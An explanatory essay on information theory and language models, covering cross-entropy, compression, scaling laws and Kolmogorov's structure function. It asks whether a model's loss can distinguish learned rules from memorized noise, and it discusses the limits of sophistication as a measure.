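# Can a language model's loss tell learned structure from memorized noise?

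## What does a model's loss measure, and why is it read as intelligence?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each token using those probabilities. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce its loss on a large body of text. They also use loss to compare models and to plan larger ones.

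Loss can fall because the model has learned a rule, such as one of spelling or arithmetic, that applies to new text. It can also fall because the model has memorized particular strings, such as somebody's phone number, that don't help it predict anything else. The difference matters for forecasts of what future models will do, for the privacy of people whose data is in training sets, and for the old argument that compressing data well amounts to intelligence. The tools for telling the two apart come mostly from information theory and use bits as their unit of measurement.

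### Bits, entropy and cross-entropy

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Shannon measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

One of Shannon's examples is a source that emits letters at random, with probability ½ for A, ¼ for B, and ⅛ each for C and D. Codewords of equal length would take two bits per letter. Shannon's code instead uses 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split the string 100111 into 10, 0 and 111 and read BAD. The average length is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

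Each letter in this code takes log2(1/p) bits, where p is its probability. Half of all binary strings begin with 0, so giving A the codeword 0 reserves half of them for A. A codeword of n digits reserves a share of 2^(−n), and the shares cannot add up to more than one. Average codeword length is lowest when each letter's share equals its probability, and solving 2^(−n) = p gives n = log2(1/p). An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about ten bits, and a certain event takes zero.

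The entropy of a source is the average of log2(1/p) over the symbols it emits, here 1.75 bits. No code can use fewer bits per symbol on average, and the best code that gives each symbol its own codeword comes within one bit of the entropy (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*).

Now suppose the sender built the code for the wrong frequencies, with D coming up half of the time, C a quarter, and A and B an eighth each. The common letter A now takes three bits, and the average over the real source rises to 2.625 bits per letter. This average is the cross-entropy, the average of log2(1/q), where q is the probability the sender assumed. It exceeds the entropy by 0.875 bits. This excess is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits per letter due to using the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when the probabilities are right.

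A language model's loss is a cross-entropy of this kind, with text as the source and the model's predictions as q. It is the sum of the text's entropy and the KL divergence, which measures the model's errors. Software usually computes the loss with natural logarithms and reports it in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Because models split text into tokens differently, comparisons between them use bits per character.

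### From predictor to compressor

Predicted probabilities are rarely powers of two. A probability of 0.37 requires 1.43 bits, but a codeword must be a whole number of bits long. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the whole message as one number.

An encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the letters' true probabilities, so A gets 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.75, C gets 0.75 to 0.875 and D gets the rest. To encode BAD, it keeps B's piece, divides it in the same proportions and keeps A's share, 0.5 to 0.625. It then divides that share and keeps D's part, 0.609375 to 0.625. The width of this last interval is 1/64, the product of the three probabilities, and six binary digits identify it, 100111, the same string as before. A decoder with the same probabilities recovers the letters by checking which piece the number falls into at each step.

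With a language model, the proportions change after every token, and sender and receiver both run the model to compute them. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues note in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that the finished code is at most about two bits longer than the sum of log2(1/p) over the whole message. That sum is the loss times the number of tokens, so a model with lower loss on a text compresses that text better. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, also compressed image patches to 43.4% of their size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG.

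The receiver also needs the model to decompress the text. Delétang and colleagues used Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common tool gzip. When they included the parameters, at two bytes each, the 8.9% became 1,408.9%, about fourteen times the original file. The model's size becomes negligible relative to the text if the same model compresses a vast amount of it, which is why reported losses leave it out.

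### The shortest program and the two-part code

A two-part code describes data by combining a model with the data encoded using that model. Entropy can't be used to find how short such a description of a single file could be, because it requires a source with known probabilities. In the 1960s, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proposed a measure that doesn't require these probabilities. This measure, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts.

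The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, since a compiler of fixed length can translate one language into another. A million binary digits of π have a tiny complexity because a fixed program can compute them, given about 30 more bits to specify how many digits to print. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are too few short programs to describe most strings. At most about one string in a thousand can have a description ten bits shorter than itself. Grünwald and Vitányi also stress a practical drawback, which is that no program can compute K(x) for arbitrary strings.

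Any model does give an upper limit, however. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, write it as

K(X) ≤ K(M) + L_M(X) + a constant,

where K(M) is the length of the model's description and L_M(X) the length of the data X once the model has compressed it. A larger model part can buy a shorter data part, and Kolmogorov's structure function traces the best possible terms of that trade.

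### Training loss and held-out loss

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Training loss is the loss on the text the model was trained on. Held-out loss is the loss on text that the developers kept out of training.

For years the distinction hardly mattered in practice. Most large models went through their data once, and the training program scored each batch before the model learned from it, so every score was in effect a score on new text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) could therefore use the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the held-out loss.

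As fresh text runs short, developers train on the same data many times, and a lower training loss then no longer reliably means a lower loss on held-out text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on a billion tokens and varied the batch size, the number of text sequences used for each update. With batches of 512, training loss eventually fell below that of the runs with batches of 64, but held-out loss stayed worse and then rose. The best held-out loss was 3.124 nats with batches of 512 and 2.977 with batches of 64. Batches of 16 also ended with lower training loss and higher held-out loss than batches of 64.

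In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted a factor between 0 and 1 for how useful a repeated token is compared with a fresh one. In their models of up to 600 million parameters, the factor fell with each further pass over the data, and the total benefit of repetition levelled off.

### The scaling law

Held-out loss falls with scale in a regular way. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described loss as a power of the computing used in training, with an exponent of about 0.054, so that ten times the computing cuts the loss by roughly 12%. That formula has no floor. The form now in common use adds one:

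L(N, D) = E + (N/N₀)^(−a) + (D/D₀)^(−b)

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The term with N is the penalty for a finite model, and the term with D is the penalty for finite training data. N₀ and D₀ are the model size and the amount of data at which the corresponding penalty equals one unit of loss. The exponents a and b determine how fast the penalties shrink as N and D grow.

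Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an equivalent formula to more than 400 models, estimated E at 1.69 nats per token, and held that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. That is a strong claim to make about a fitted constant. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published plot, refitted the curve and got 1.82; the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. For Chinchilla's own 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the refitted formula predicts a loss just under 2 nats, with the penalties for size and data contributing only about 0.08 each. The correction to E, 0.13 nats, was larger than either penalty. The formula is also open to doubt. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that it often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support.

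### Why researchers read loss as intelligence

Loss is read as intelligence partly because text is about nearly everything, so a program that keeps getting better at predicting text should have to get better at the things that text describes. Some researchers have long held that compression and intelligence are fundamentally the same. There is also evidence that models with lower loss tend to perform better. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, addressed the concern that loss might be falling only through "spurious details" of the training corpus by showing that lower loss went with better results across a broad range of language tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, then compared 31 public models on recently published text. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score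 was around −0.95 in each of three areas, knowledge, coding and mathematics. However, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports models with lower loss that did worse on reasoning tasks after further training. All three works measured loss on held-out text, but none shows what the models learned that lowered their loss.

### Sums and keys

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 417 + 268 = 685, and 1,000 random 128-bit keys, each printed after the name of the account it opens. Each sum and each key appears only once.

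A model that has learned the format but not the arithmetic might treat all 1,799 possible totals as equally likely, and would then need almost 11 bits for each answer. A model that can add needs close to none. It saves about 11,000 bits on the corpus and as much again on any thousand new sums. (The numbers being added still cost about 20 bits per sum, since no rule predicts which ones somebody will pick.)

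The keys follow no rule. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses randomly generated keys like these as an example of data with negligible learnable content. A model can still store them. On a later pass through the corpus, it predicts every key from the account name, and the training loss, totalled over the corpus, drops by 128,000 bits. New accounts have new keys, and each still adds 128 bits to the loss. This drop would not appear during a first pass, because each key is new when the model reaches it.

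Storage works on sums too. A model could keep a list of the 1,000 answers without being able to add.

| What the model has acquired | Bits saved on the training corpus | Bits saved on 1,000 new sums and 1,000 new keys |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for addition | about 11,000 | about 11,000 |
| A list of the 1,000 answers | about 11,000 | almost none |
| A list of the 1,000 keys | 128,000 | none |

Training loss gives the same figure for the rule and for the list of answers, and by far the largest figure for the keys, which are useless anywhere else. The two-part code distinguishes these cases better because it also counts the length of the model. A program for addition is short, and it stays the same length whether the corpus holds a thousand sums or a million. A list of random keys is about as long as the keys themselves, so storing them in the model moves 128,000 bits from the data part to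 the model part without shrinking the total.

This corpus is easy to sort because its author knows which lines follow a rule. Ordinary text has no such labels, and held-out loss only partly substitutes for them. Memorizing all 1,000 keys may not lower a model's loss on new text, but memorizing a person's date of birth, which also follows from no rule, lowers its loss on new pages about that person. In unsorted text, can any measure distinguish reductions in loss due to learned rules from those due to memorization?

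## How does the structure function split data into structure and noise?

Kolmogorov proposed the structure function in the early 1970s. For a single string of data, it gives the length of the shortest description of the string once a model is known, using the best model of a given length. These values form a curve as the model length varies, and one point on the curve divides the string's information into structure and noise.

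Kolmogorov presented the idea at a symposium in Tallinn, in 1974 according to the information theorist Thomas Cover, or in 1973 according to *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi. His only text about it is an abstract of a few lines, for a talk to the Moscow Mathematical Society that Pan and colleagues date to 16 April 1974. Cover recalled spending "many long hours" trying to understand the motivation. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved the main theorems three decades later, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*.

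### The definition

In Kolmogorov's version, a model is a finite set S of strings that includes the data x. One example is the set of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 110 ones. The complexity of the set, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that prints all of its members and then halts. Once the receiver has this list, the sender can identify x by its position, which takes log2 |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The structure function is

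h_x(a) = min { log2 |S| : x in S, K(S) ≤ a }

The best model of at most a bits is the smallest set containing x that a program of that length can list. This set gives a two-part code for x, so the total length, a + h_x(a), cannot fall below K(x) by more than a constant.

Language models assign probabilities instead of listing strings, and a second version of the function covers them:

h_x(a) = min { log2(1/P(x)) : P(x) > 0, K(P) ≤ a }

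Here P is a probability distribution over strings and K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The two versions agree to within terms on the order of the logarithm of the string's length. A set S corresponds to the distribution that gives each member a probability of 1/|S|, so log2(1/P(x)) equals log2 |S|. Conversely, the strings at least as probable as x under P form a set with at most 1/P(x) members.

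A set can also predict a string one symbol at a time. Suppose S contains 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000, and the data is 0100. Three of the four members begin with 0, so the first digit has a probability of 3/4. One of those three has 1 as its second digit, so the second digit has a probability of 1/3. The other two digits are then certain. The product is 1/4, so the total loss is log2 4 = 2 bits, which is also the number of bits needed to give the string's position in the list. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved more generally that, up to logarithmic terms, h_x(a) is the lowest total loss on x that any predictor with a description of at most a bits can achieve.

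### Reading the curve

Suppose x is n bits long. With almost no bits for the model, the best set is usually the set of all n-bit strings, and the data part takes n bits. A model of about K(x) bits can list x alone, which leaves nothing for the data part. If the model takes a bits and the data part takes h bits, no two-part code can fall below the line a + h = K(x).

Between its two ends, the curve always falls by at least one bit for each bit added to the model. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) explains why. You can cut the list of members in half and keep the half that contains x. Naming that half adds one bit to the model and removes one bit from the data part. The total doesn't change, because the added bit is one digit of the string's position in the list.

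Wherever the curve falls faster than this, the total gets shorter. The added bits then describe a regularity, and stating a rule once shortens the encoding everywhere the rule applies. Pan and colleagues give the example of a string with one stretch of alternating digits, one with a 1 inserted at every prime-numbered position, and one of random digits. The first drop comes when a very short model captures the alternation. The second comes when the model is long enough to include a program that generates prime numbers. After that, added bits can only record the random stretch, almost digit by digit.

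The curve first meets the line a + h = K(x) at the minimal sufficient statistic. A model is sufficient if its two-part code is as short as the shortest program for the data, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest such model. Its length is the number of bits of structure in x, and the length of the data part there is the number of bits of noise. Models to the left of this point underfit because they miss some regularity. Models to the right overfit because each extra bit copies one bit of noise, so the curve follows the line down to zero, apart from small bumps.

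Noise in this sense is whatever could have been different without making the data less typical of the model. Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate this with a picture of rain sent over a channel of limited capacity. The sender transmits only that the picture shows rain, and the receiver places the drops at random.

### Three strings of 1,000 bits

If the receiver already knows its length, a string of 1,000 bits with 110 ones and no other pattern has about 10 bits of structure and 495 bits of noise. The number of ones could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so specifying it takes about 10 bits. About 2^495 strings of this length have 110 ones, so identifying this string among them takes about 495 more bits. The total of 505 bits is close to K(x) because there is no other pattern to shorten the description.

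Most of the saving comes from the first few bits of the model. Three bits can place the count between 0 and 127, the lowest eighth of the range from 0 to 1,023, which cuts the data part from 1,000 bits to about 545. Seven more bits fix the count at 110 and reduce the data part by another 50. After that, each bit added to the model removes only one bit from the data part. For example, using 200 more bits to specify which portion of the list contains the string reduces the data part to 295 bits and leaves the total at 505.

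The probability version gives nearly the same answer. If the model is a coin that produces a 1 11% of the time, each 1 takes 3.18 bits and each 0 takes 0.17. The whole string takes 500 bits, or half a bit per symbol, and stating the percentage takes about 7 more. Gács and colleagues point out that ordinary statistics also treats the number of 1s as a sufficient statistic for tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Given the count, every order of the tosses is equally likely whatever the bias, so the order contains no further information about the coin.

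For a string of 1,000 fair-coin tosses, the best model is the set of all 1,000-bit strings. The string's complexity is almost certainly about 1,000 bits, so the curve meets the line at once. Specifying the number of ones would take 10 bits, but with a count near 500 it would shorten the rest of the description by only about 5.

A string that alternates between 0 and 1 is the opposite case. If its length is known, a very short program prints it, and the curve drops to zero almost immediately. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives a similar example in which somebody stops recording an endless alternation at an arbitrary moment. The pattern then belongs to the model, and the number of repetitions belongs to the data part. For 500 repetitions, that would be about 9 bits of noise.

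| String of 1,000 bits | Structure (bits) | Noise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-coin tosses | almost none | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 110 ones, no other pattern | about 10 | about 495 | about 505 |
| Alternating 0 and 1 | a few | none | a few |

Kolmogorov complexity puts the coin tosses and the alternating string at opposite extremes, although neither has much structure.

### How well a model fits

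Data can belong to a set and still be a very unusual member of it. A string of 1,000 zeros belongs to the set of all 1,000-bit strings, but nobody would accept fair coin tosses as an explanation of it. Randomness deficiency measures the misfit:

δ(x | S) = log2 |S| − K(x | S)

K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given S. The string of zeros has a deficiency close to 1,000 bits in the set of all 1,000-bit strings. The string with 110 ones has a deficiency of about 495 bits in that set and about zero in the set of strings with 110 ones. Fewer than one in a thousand members of any set have a deficiency above 10 bits.

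A model with low deficiency can still be a bad model. For example, every string is perfectly typical of the set that contains only itself. Vereshchagin and Shen give a less obvious example: the set of all n-bit strings except one random string unrelated to the data x. x is as typical of this set as it is of the full set, but the model now takes about n bits to describe, because it identifies the missing string, and those bits don't describe x.

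Vereshchagin and Vitányi's central theorem is that, among all models of at most a bits, the one with the shortest data part also has the lowest deficiency, up to logarithmic terms. This deficiency equals h_x(a) + a − K(x), the height of the curve above the line. For the string with 110 ones, the height at the left end of the curve is 1,000 − 505 = 495 bits, which matches the deficiency above. The theorem holds for every individual string, not just with high probability, even when the process that produced the data is not among the models.

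This is useful because no program can compute that lowest deficiency, or even approach it steadily from above or below. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine scientists who compete to explain the same data. None of them can prove that their model leaves no regularity unexplained, but they can all compare the total lengths of their two-part codes. A program that runs all possible programs in parallel and keeps the shortest code found so far would eventually find the best one, but nobody could tell when it had.

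The theorem requires the data part to be measured as log2 |S| or log2(1/P(x)), not as the length of the shortest description of x given the model. Suppose we model the 1,000 zeros from before with either a fair coin or a coin that always gives zero. A tiny program can print the zeros given either model, so the shortest descriptions don't favor either coin. The code length under the model's own probabilities is 1,000 bits for the fair coin and 0 bits for the other. A language model's loss is also a code length under the model's own probabilities.

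### Sophistication

The structure in a string also has a name of its own, sophistication, which comes from Koppel, who described models as programs instead of sets. In Vitányi's formal version, the model is a function f that turns an input d into the data x, and

soph(x) = min { K(f) : K(f) + l_x(f) = K(x) }

where l_x(f) is the length of the shortest input from which f produces x, and the equality holds up to a constant. Sophistication is the length of the shortest function that reaches the minimum total.

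The function must be total, meaning that it halts on every input. Without this condition, the interpreter of a programming language could serve as the model for every string, with the shortest program for x as its input. The combined length of model and input would be K(x), as required, but the model would be the same few bits whether x recorded coin tosses or observations of the planets, so any law in the data would count as noise. The condition excludes the interpreter because some programs run forever. The rule that a program for S must print the full list and then halt serves the same purpose.

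Vitányi showed that the amount of structure is the same, up to a logarithmic term, whether the model is a finite set, a probability distribution or a total function. The choice among them therefore has little effect on how the data is split into structure and noise.

### The shapes the curve can take

The curve can have any shape that meets the constraints already described. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that for every curve that starts at n or below, falls by at least one bit per extra bit of model complexity, and reaches zero at K(x), some string x has a structure function that approximates it. The approximation is close if the curve is simple to describe.

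Two strings of the same length and the same Kolmogorov complexity can therefore differ completely in structure. If one consists of random digits followed by zeros, its curve meets the line almost at once. The other's curve may fall by only one bit for each bit added to the model until the model is nearly as long as K(x), and then drop to zero. No model of intermediate length explains anything about such a string, and its simplest adequate explanation is the string itself. Kolmogorov's abstract drew a related distinction between two senses of randomness. A string without a simple definition is random in a "negative" sense, but it is random in the positive, probabilistic sense only if its curve reaches the line early. Strings whose curves drop this late do exist, although random processes with short descriptions almost never produce them.

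These theorems hold only to within an error on the order of the logarithm of the string's length. For 1,000 bits, the logarithm is about 10, as large as the whole model of the string with 110 ones. The theorems alone are therefore too coarse to establish the split in that example, which comes from counting the members of the sets. For a corpus of a trillion bits, the logarithm is only about 40.

### From the curve to a language model

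Pan and colleagues apply the structure function to language models. The training corpus is x, the length of the model's description is a, and the total training loss over the corpus is the data part. The curve gives the lowest training loss that any model of a given description length could reach, whatever its architecture.

As the permitted length grows, the best models first capture grammar, which recurs in every sentence, then common facts, and then rarer ones. Pan and colleagues build this order into a simplified mathematical model of text. Past the minimal sufficient statistic, only noise is left, such as which of several phrasings an author happened to choose for a fact. But if many people quote the same wording, that wording is structure.

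On this reading, held-out loss is lowest at the minimal sufficient statistic, and any further fall in training loss is memorized noise. Memorizing noise can even raise held-out loss, as the string with 110 ones shows. Suppose new data comes from further tosses of the same 11% coin. A model that contains only the percentage has a loss of 0.50 bits per symbol on both the old string and a new one. If the model also stores the first 500 digits of the old string and gives each a probability of 99%, its loss on the old string falls to about 0.26 bits per symbol. The stored digits take about 250 bits, roughly what they remove from the data part, so the total is no shorter. On a new string of 1,000 tosses, about one in five of the first 500 predictions is wrong. Each error adds 6.6 bits, and the loss rises to about 0.91 bits per symbol.

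In the corpus of sums and keys, the curve drops steeply once the model is long enough to include a program for addition. Longer models can also store the random keys, but this lowers the curve by only one bit for each bit added to the model. Storing the keys need not raise held-out loss, because each key affects predictions only after the name of its own account. In principle, the structure function can therefore separate a learned rule from a memorized string, even when memorizing the string lowers training loss much more.

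### What the mapping assumes

Applying the structure function to a network requires the network's description length, which is not the same as its parameter count. A network with 7 billion parameters takes 112 billion bits to store at two bytes per parameter. Before training, though, those parameters are usually pseudo-random numbers that a short program can regenerate from a seed, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Training can greatly lengthen the description without adding parameters. The description still need not be longer than the training program, its random seeds and the corpus combined, since rerunning the program would reproduce the network.

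Pan and colleagues put model size on the horizontal axis of the structure function and compare the curve with the scaling laws. This works only if networks with more parameters also have longer descriptions after training. But two networks of the same size may have descriptions of very different lengths, and the length of a single network's description changes as it trains.

The mapping also assumes that training finds the best model of each length. The structure function is a minimum over all possible programs, including ones that would take centuries to run, and a real network's training loss can be far above this minimum. Like the set with one random string deleted, such a network may contain bits that describe nothing in the corpus. Structure comes before noise on the ideal curve, but a real network may memorize keys before it has learned to add. A training loss above the ideal minimum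 therefore doesn't rule out memorized noise.

The claim about held-out loss also assumes that details which occur only once in the training corpus don't come up again in new text. A date of birth within a known century takes about 15 bits to encode. If the date appears on twenty pages of the corpus, one copy in the model replaces about 300 bits in the data part, so the date counts as structure. If it appears on only one page, moving it into the model saves nothing overall, so it counts as noise. But memorizing it would help on new pages about the same person, so held-out loss would fall below its supposed minimum. Pan and colleagues expect the minimal sufficient statistic to grow with the corpus, so a date that is noise in a small corpus can become structure in a larger one.

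## Why does the ideal split break down on real data?

The structure function minimizes over every model that a program could describe. This generality makes its theorems hold for each individual string, but it also causes most of the trouble in applying it to a corpus. The split can't be computed. Worse, for nearly any string that a real process could produce, the theory allows a tiny model that would fit almost any other string equally well.

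### No program can find the split

A search for ever shorter programs gives better and better upper limits on K(x), but sophistication can't be approximated this way. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette point out in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) that sophistication involves two coupled searches, one over models and one over ways to specify the data given a model. The model part of a new best two-part code may be longer or shorter than the previous best code's, so its length is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the amount of structure.

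Proof doesn't help much either, because Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent formal system, such as standard set theory, has a constant L such that it cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. Suppose it could for a very large L. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order until it found one that some string has complexity above L, and print that string. This program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log2 L bits to state L, which is far less than L, so the string would have a program shorter than L bits, contradicting the proof.

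The same limit applies to sophistication. A string's sophistication exceeds its complexity by at most a constant, because the set containing only that string is always an acceptable model. A proof that a particular string has a lot of structure would therefore also prove that it has high complexity.

Researchers can still compare two models by the total length of their codes, but total length doesn't measure how much structure the data has.

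### A model that fits almost everything

Even if someone could compute the structure function, its curve would be flat for every string with little information about the halting problem. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) shows this using a construction by Gács and colleagues. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it for all cases. A flat curve means that the total length of the two-part code falls to K(x) with a model of very few bits, and longer models don't shorten it further.

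For a string x of complexity k, the construction starts by running all programs of up to k bits in parallel and listing each new string they output. The list will eventually contain every string of complexity at most k, including x, but nobody can tell when it is complete, because a program that is still running may yet halt.

For example, suppose the complete list has 13 strings, at positions 0 to 12. In binary, 13 is 1101. If x is at position 6, or 0110, its position first differs from 1101 in the first digit, and the model is the set of eight strings whose positions begin with 0. If x is at position 9, or 1001, the first difference is in the second digit, and the model is the set of four strings whose positions begin with 10. If x is at position 12, or 1100, the first difference is in the fourth digit, and the model contains only x.

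Every position that begins with the shared digits followed by a 0 is lower than the total, so each group eventually fills up. A program given k, the number of digits and the shared prefix can wait until the whole group has appeared, print it and halt, as the rules for models require. Each additional shared digit adds one bit to the model and halves the group, so specifying x's position within the group takes one bit less. The two parts always add up to about k bits, apart from logarithmic terms, so the group is a sufficient statistic for x.

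But the group's description contains almost no information about x except its complexity. More than half of the list always falls into the first group, which has no shared prefix. For a corpus with a complexity of a trillion bits, stating k takes roughly 40 bits, and the program that builds the list has a fixed length. Grammar, facts and typing errors all go into the position number, which counts as noise.

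The exceptions are strings near the end of the list, whose positions share many leading digits with the total. Anyone who has such a string can run the search until it appears and read the first digits of the total from its position. The first m digits are enough to determine which programs of up to about m bits halt, because every such program that will ever halt has done so by the time the list reaches the length those digits indicate. The position of a string x can therefore share its first m digits with the total only if x contains about m bits of information about the halting problem. Epstein measures this information as the number of bits by which a complete table of halting answers would shorten the shortest program for x.

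Real data is very unlikely to contain much halting information. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that a random process that a program can simulate has a chance of at most about 2^(−d) of producing a string with d bits of information about any fixed string, such as the first digits of the total. For 30 bits, that is about one in a billion. Later processing can't add much either, because running data through a program adds at most about as many bits of halting information as there are bits in the program.

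Epstein also adopts Leonid Levin's postulate that strings rich in halting information don't occur in nature at all, and concludes that the unrestricted theory doesn't study strings in the physical world. The postulate is a conjecture about physics, and Epstein notes that it conflicts with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. But the objection doesn't depend on the postulate, because the bound on probabilities is a theorem.

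Vereshchagin and Shen, who work within the theory, write that a closely related result "looks like a failure". Their example is a digitized copy of an old, scratched recording. Wherever the curve drops steeply to a model, that model contains the same information as the first digits of the count of strings on a list. Recordings of two different pieces could therefore have the same model, although one might hope that a recording's minimal sufficient statistic would describe the original music and the general character of the noise, and leave the individual scratches to the data part.

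Pan and colleagues' order of grammar before facts can therefore hold only in a narrower class of models than the structure function allows. In the full class, the list model already reaches the minimum total at some tens of bits plus a fixed program, and no model of grammar can improve on it by more than logarithmic terms.

Epstein compares the unrestricted theory to astrology, which doesn't rule out a tropical storm and snowfall within the same hour. Finite sets quickly reach the minimum for every string anyone is likely to meet, so no data could count against them. Epstein concludes that separating a model from noise "requires substantial limitations on the group of models under consideration" and on how they may be encoded. Gács and colleagues had written in 2001 that their results were so general that further work must aim at restricting the models.

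### The machine and the slack

The definition of sophistication requires a two-part code as short as K(x) "up to a constant". Using it means choosing that constant, called the slack, and the programming language, or reference machine, that determines how long each description is. Changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant, but Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) show in *Two Problems for Sophistication* that it can change sophistication far more.

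Suppose the slack is 100 bits and a language adds 1,000 bits to the description of every set with more than one member. For a million coin tosses, the set of all million-bit strings gives a total of about 1,001,000 bits, while the set containing only these tosses gives about 1,000,000. Only the second total is within the slack, so the whole million bits count as structure. In an ordinary language almost none of them do, although K(x) is nearly the same in both languages. Bloem and colleagues prove that such languages exist for finite sets and for probability distributions. If the model class includes an interpreter that can run any program, another language makes that interpreter the selected model for any data, and everything then counts as noise.

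The rule that models must be total functions excludes this interpreter. Bloem and colleagues get around the rule by giving the interpreter a time limit based on the Ackermann function, whose value at 4 already has too many digits to write out in the observable universe. The limited interpreter always halts, and it works as well as the unlimited one for any string whose shortest program finishes in time. In some languages, the split selects it as the model for all such strings. If somebody wrote the collected works of Shakespeare into the rules of an automaton, the split would still count them as noise in the automaton's output.

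The slack alone can also change the result. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) prove in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* that for infinitely many strings, a small increase in the slack, whose size doesn't depend on the string's length, reduces sophistication by at least three quarters of that length. A string of a million bits could lose 750,000 bits of structure. But these strings contain a lot of information about which programs halt, and a corpus is unlikely to be one of them. The dependence on the language is more worrying because it affects ordinary coin tosses.

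Antunes and Fortnow proposed a version without a slack parameter, coarse sophistication, which adds the slack to the price:

csoph(x) = min over c of { soph_c(x) + c }

Here soph_c(x) is the sophistication with a slack of c bits. If a model's total is 50 bits longer than the shortest, 50 bits are now added to the model's size. In the language that penalizes larger sets, the million coin tosses have a coarse sophistication of about 2,000 bits instead of the million needed to store them, because the set of all million-bit strings takes about 1,000 bits to describe and needs about 1,000 bits of slack. Aaronson and colleagues call coarse sophistication a simple fix for the brittleness of sophistication.

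Coarse sophistication is stable on real data largely because it is always close to zero there, so it doesn't fix the underlying problem. Bloem and colleagues show that, when the models are total functions, it stays below a fixed constant for every string whose shortest program finishes within the Ackermann limit, whatever the language. When the models are finite sets, it can grow, but only to about twice the number of bits needed to state K(x). For a trillion-bit corpus, that is roughly 100 bits plus a constant.

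*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) defends sophistication as a robust measure because different model classes and ways of choosing a model agree up to logarithmic terms. It also treats sophistication as a function of the slack instead of a single number, so sudden drops become part of a string's description. This defense and the objections can both hold, because the amount of structure in ordinary data is no larger than those logarithmic terms.

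Bloem and colleagues doubt that a single correct split exists. For an image file of Monet's painting *Impression, Sunrise*, one model might cover all images, another all paintings, a third all Monets, and a fourth only this picture. Two-part codes can rule out the hypothesis that the file is a jazz recording, but nothing in the file makes the model of Monets more correct than the model of paintings.

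### Digits of π and pseudorandom keys

The ideal split also leaves almost nothing as noise when a short program can generate the data, even if nobody could discover that program from the data. The structure function gives this result for a million digits of π and for the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no practical test can distinguish from coin tosses.

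Suppose the 1,000 keys in the corpus of sums and keys came from such a generator with a 256-bit seed. Of their 128,000 bits, at most about 256 would count as noise, because a short program generates all the keys from the seed. The keys would be almost entirely predictable in principle, but a language model trained on the corpus still couldn't predict the next one, and they would be noise to any practical learner.

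One could instead measure the computation needed to produce such strings. Charles Bennett's measure, logical depth, is roughly the time a near-shortest program takes to produce a string. One of his examples, which Vereshchagin and Shen quote, is a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but anyone who has it can look up the positions without calculating them.

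Antunes and colleagues convert running time into program length by taking the length of the shortest program that runs at least as long. Measured this way, depth agrees with sophistication up to logarithmic terms. But a very short program can count to 10^100 before it halts, so even a running time of 10^100 steps converts to very few bits. A million digits of π therefore have almost no sophistication, and neither does anything else that a computer could generate in a realistic time.

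The ideal split's result for π is defensible, because the digits do follow from a rule. But the split describes what an observer with unlimited time could find, so we need a different definition for a learner with limited computing power.

### Restricting the models

Vereshchagin and Shen fix a family of models in advance. One example is the family of Hamming balls. A Hamming ball contains all strings that differ from a central string in at most a given number of places, so this family suits a message that a noisy channel has corrupted in a few positions. Short two-part codes and low randomness deficiency are still equivalent if a program can list the family and its smaller sets can cover its larger ones without much waste.

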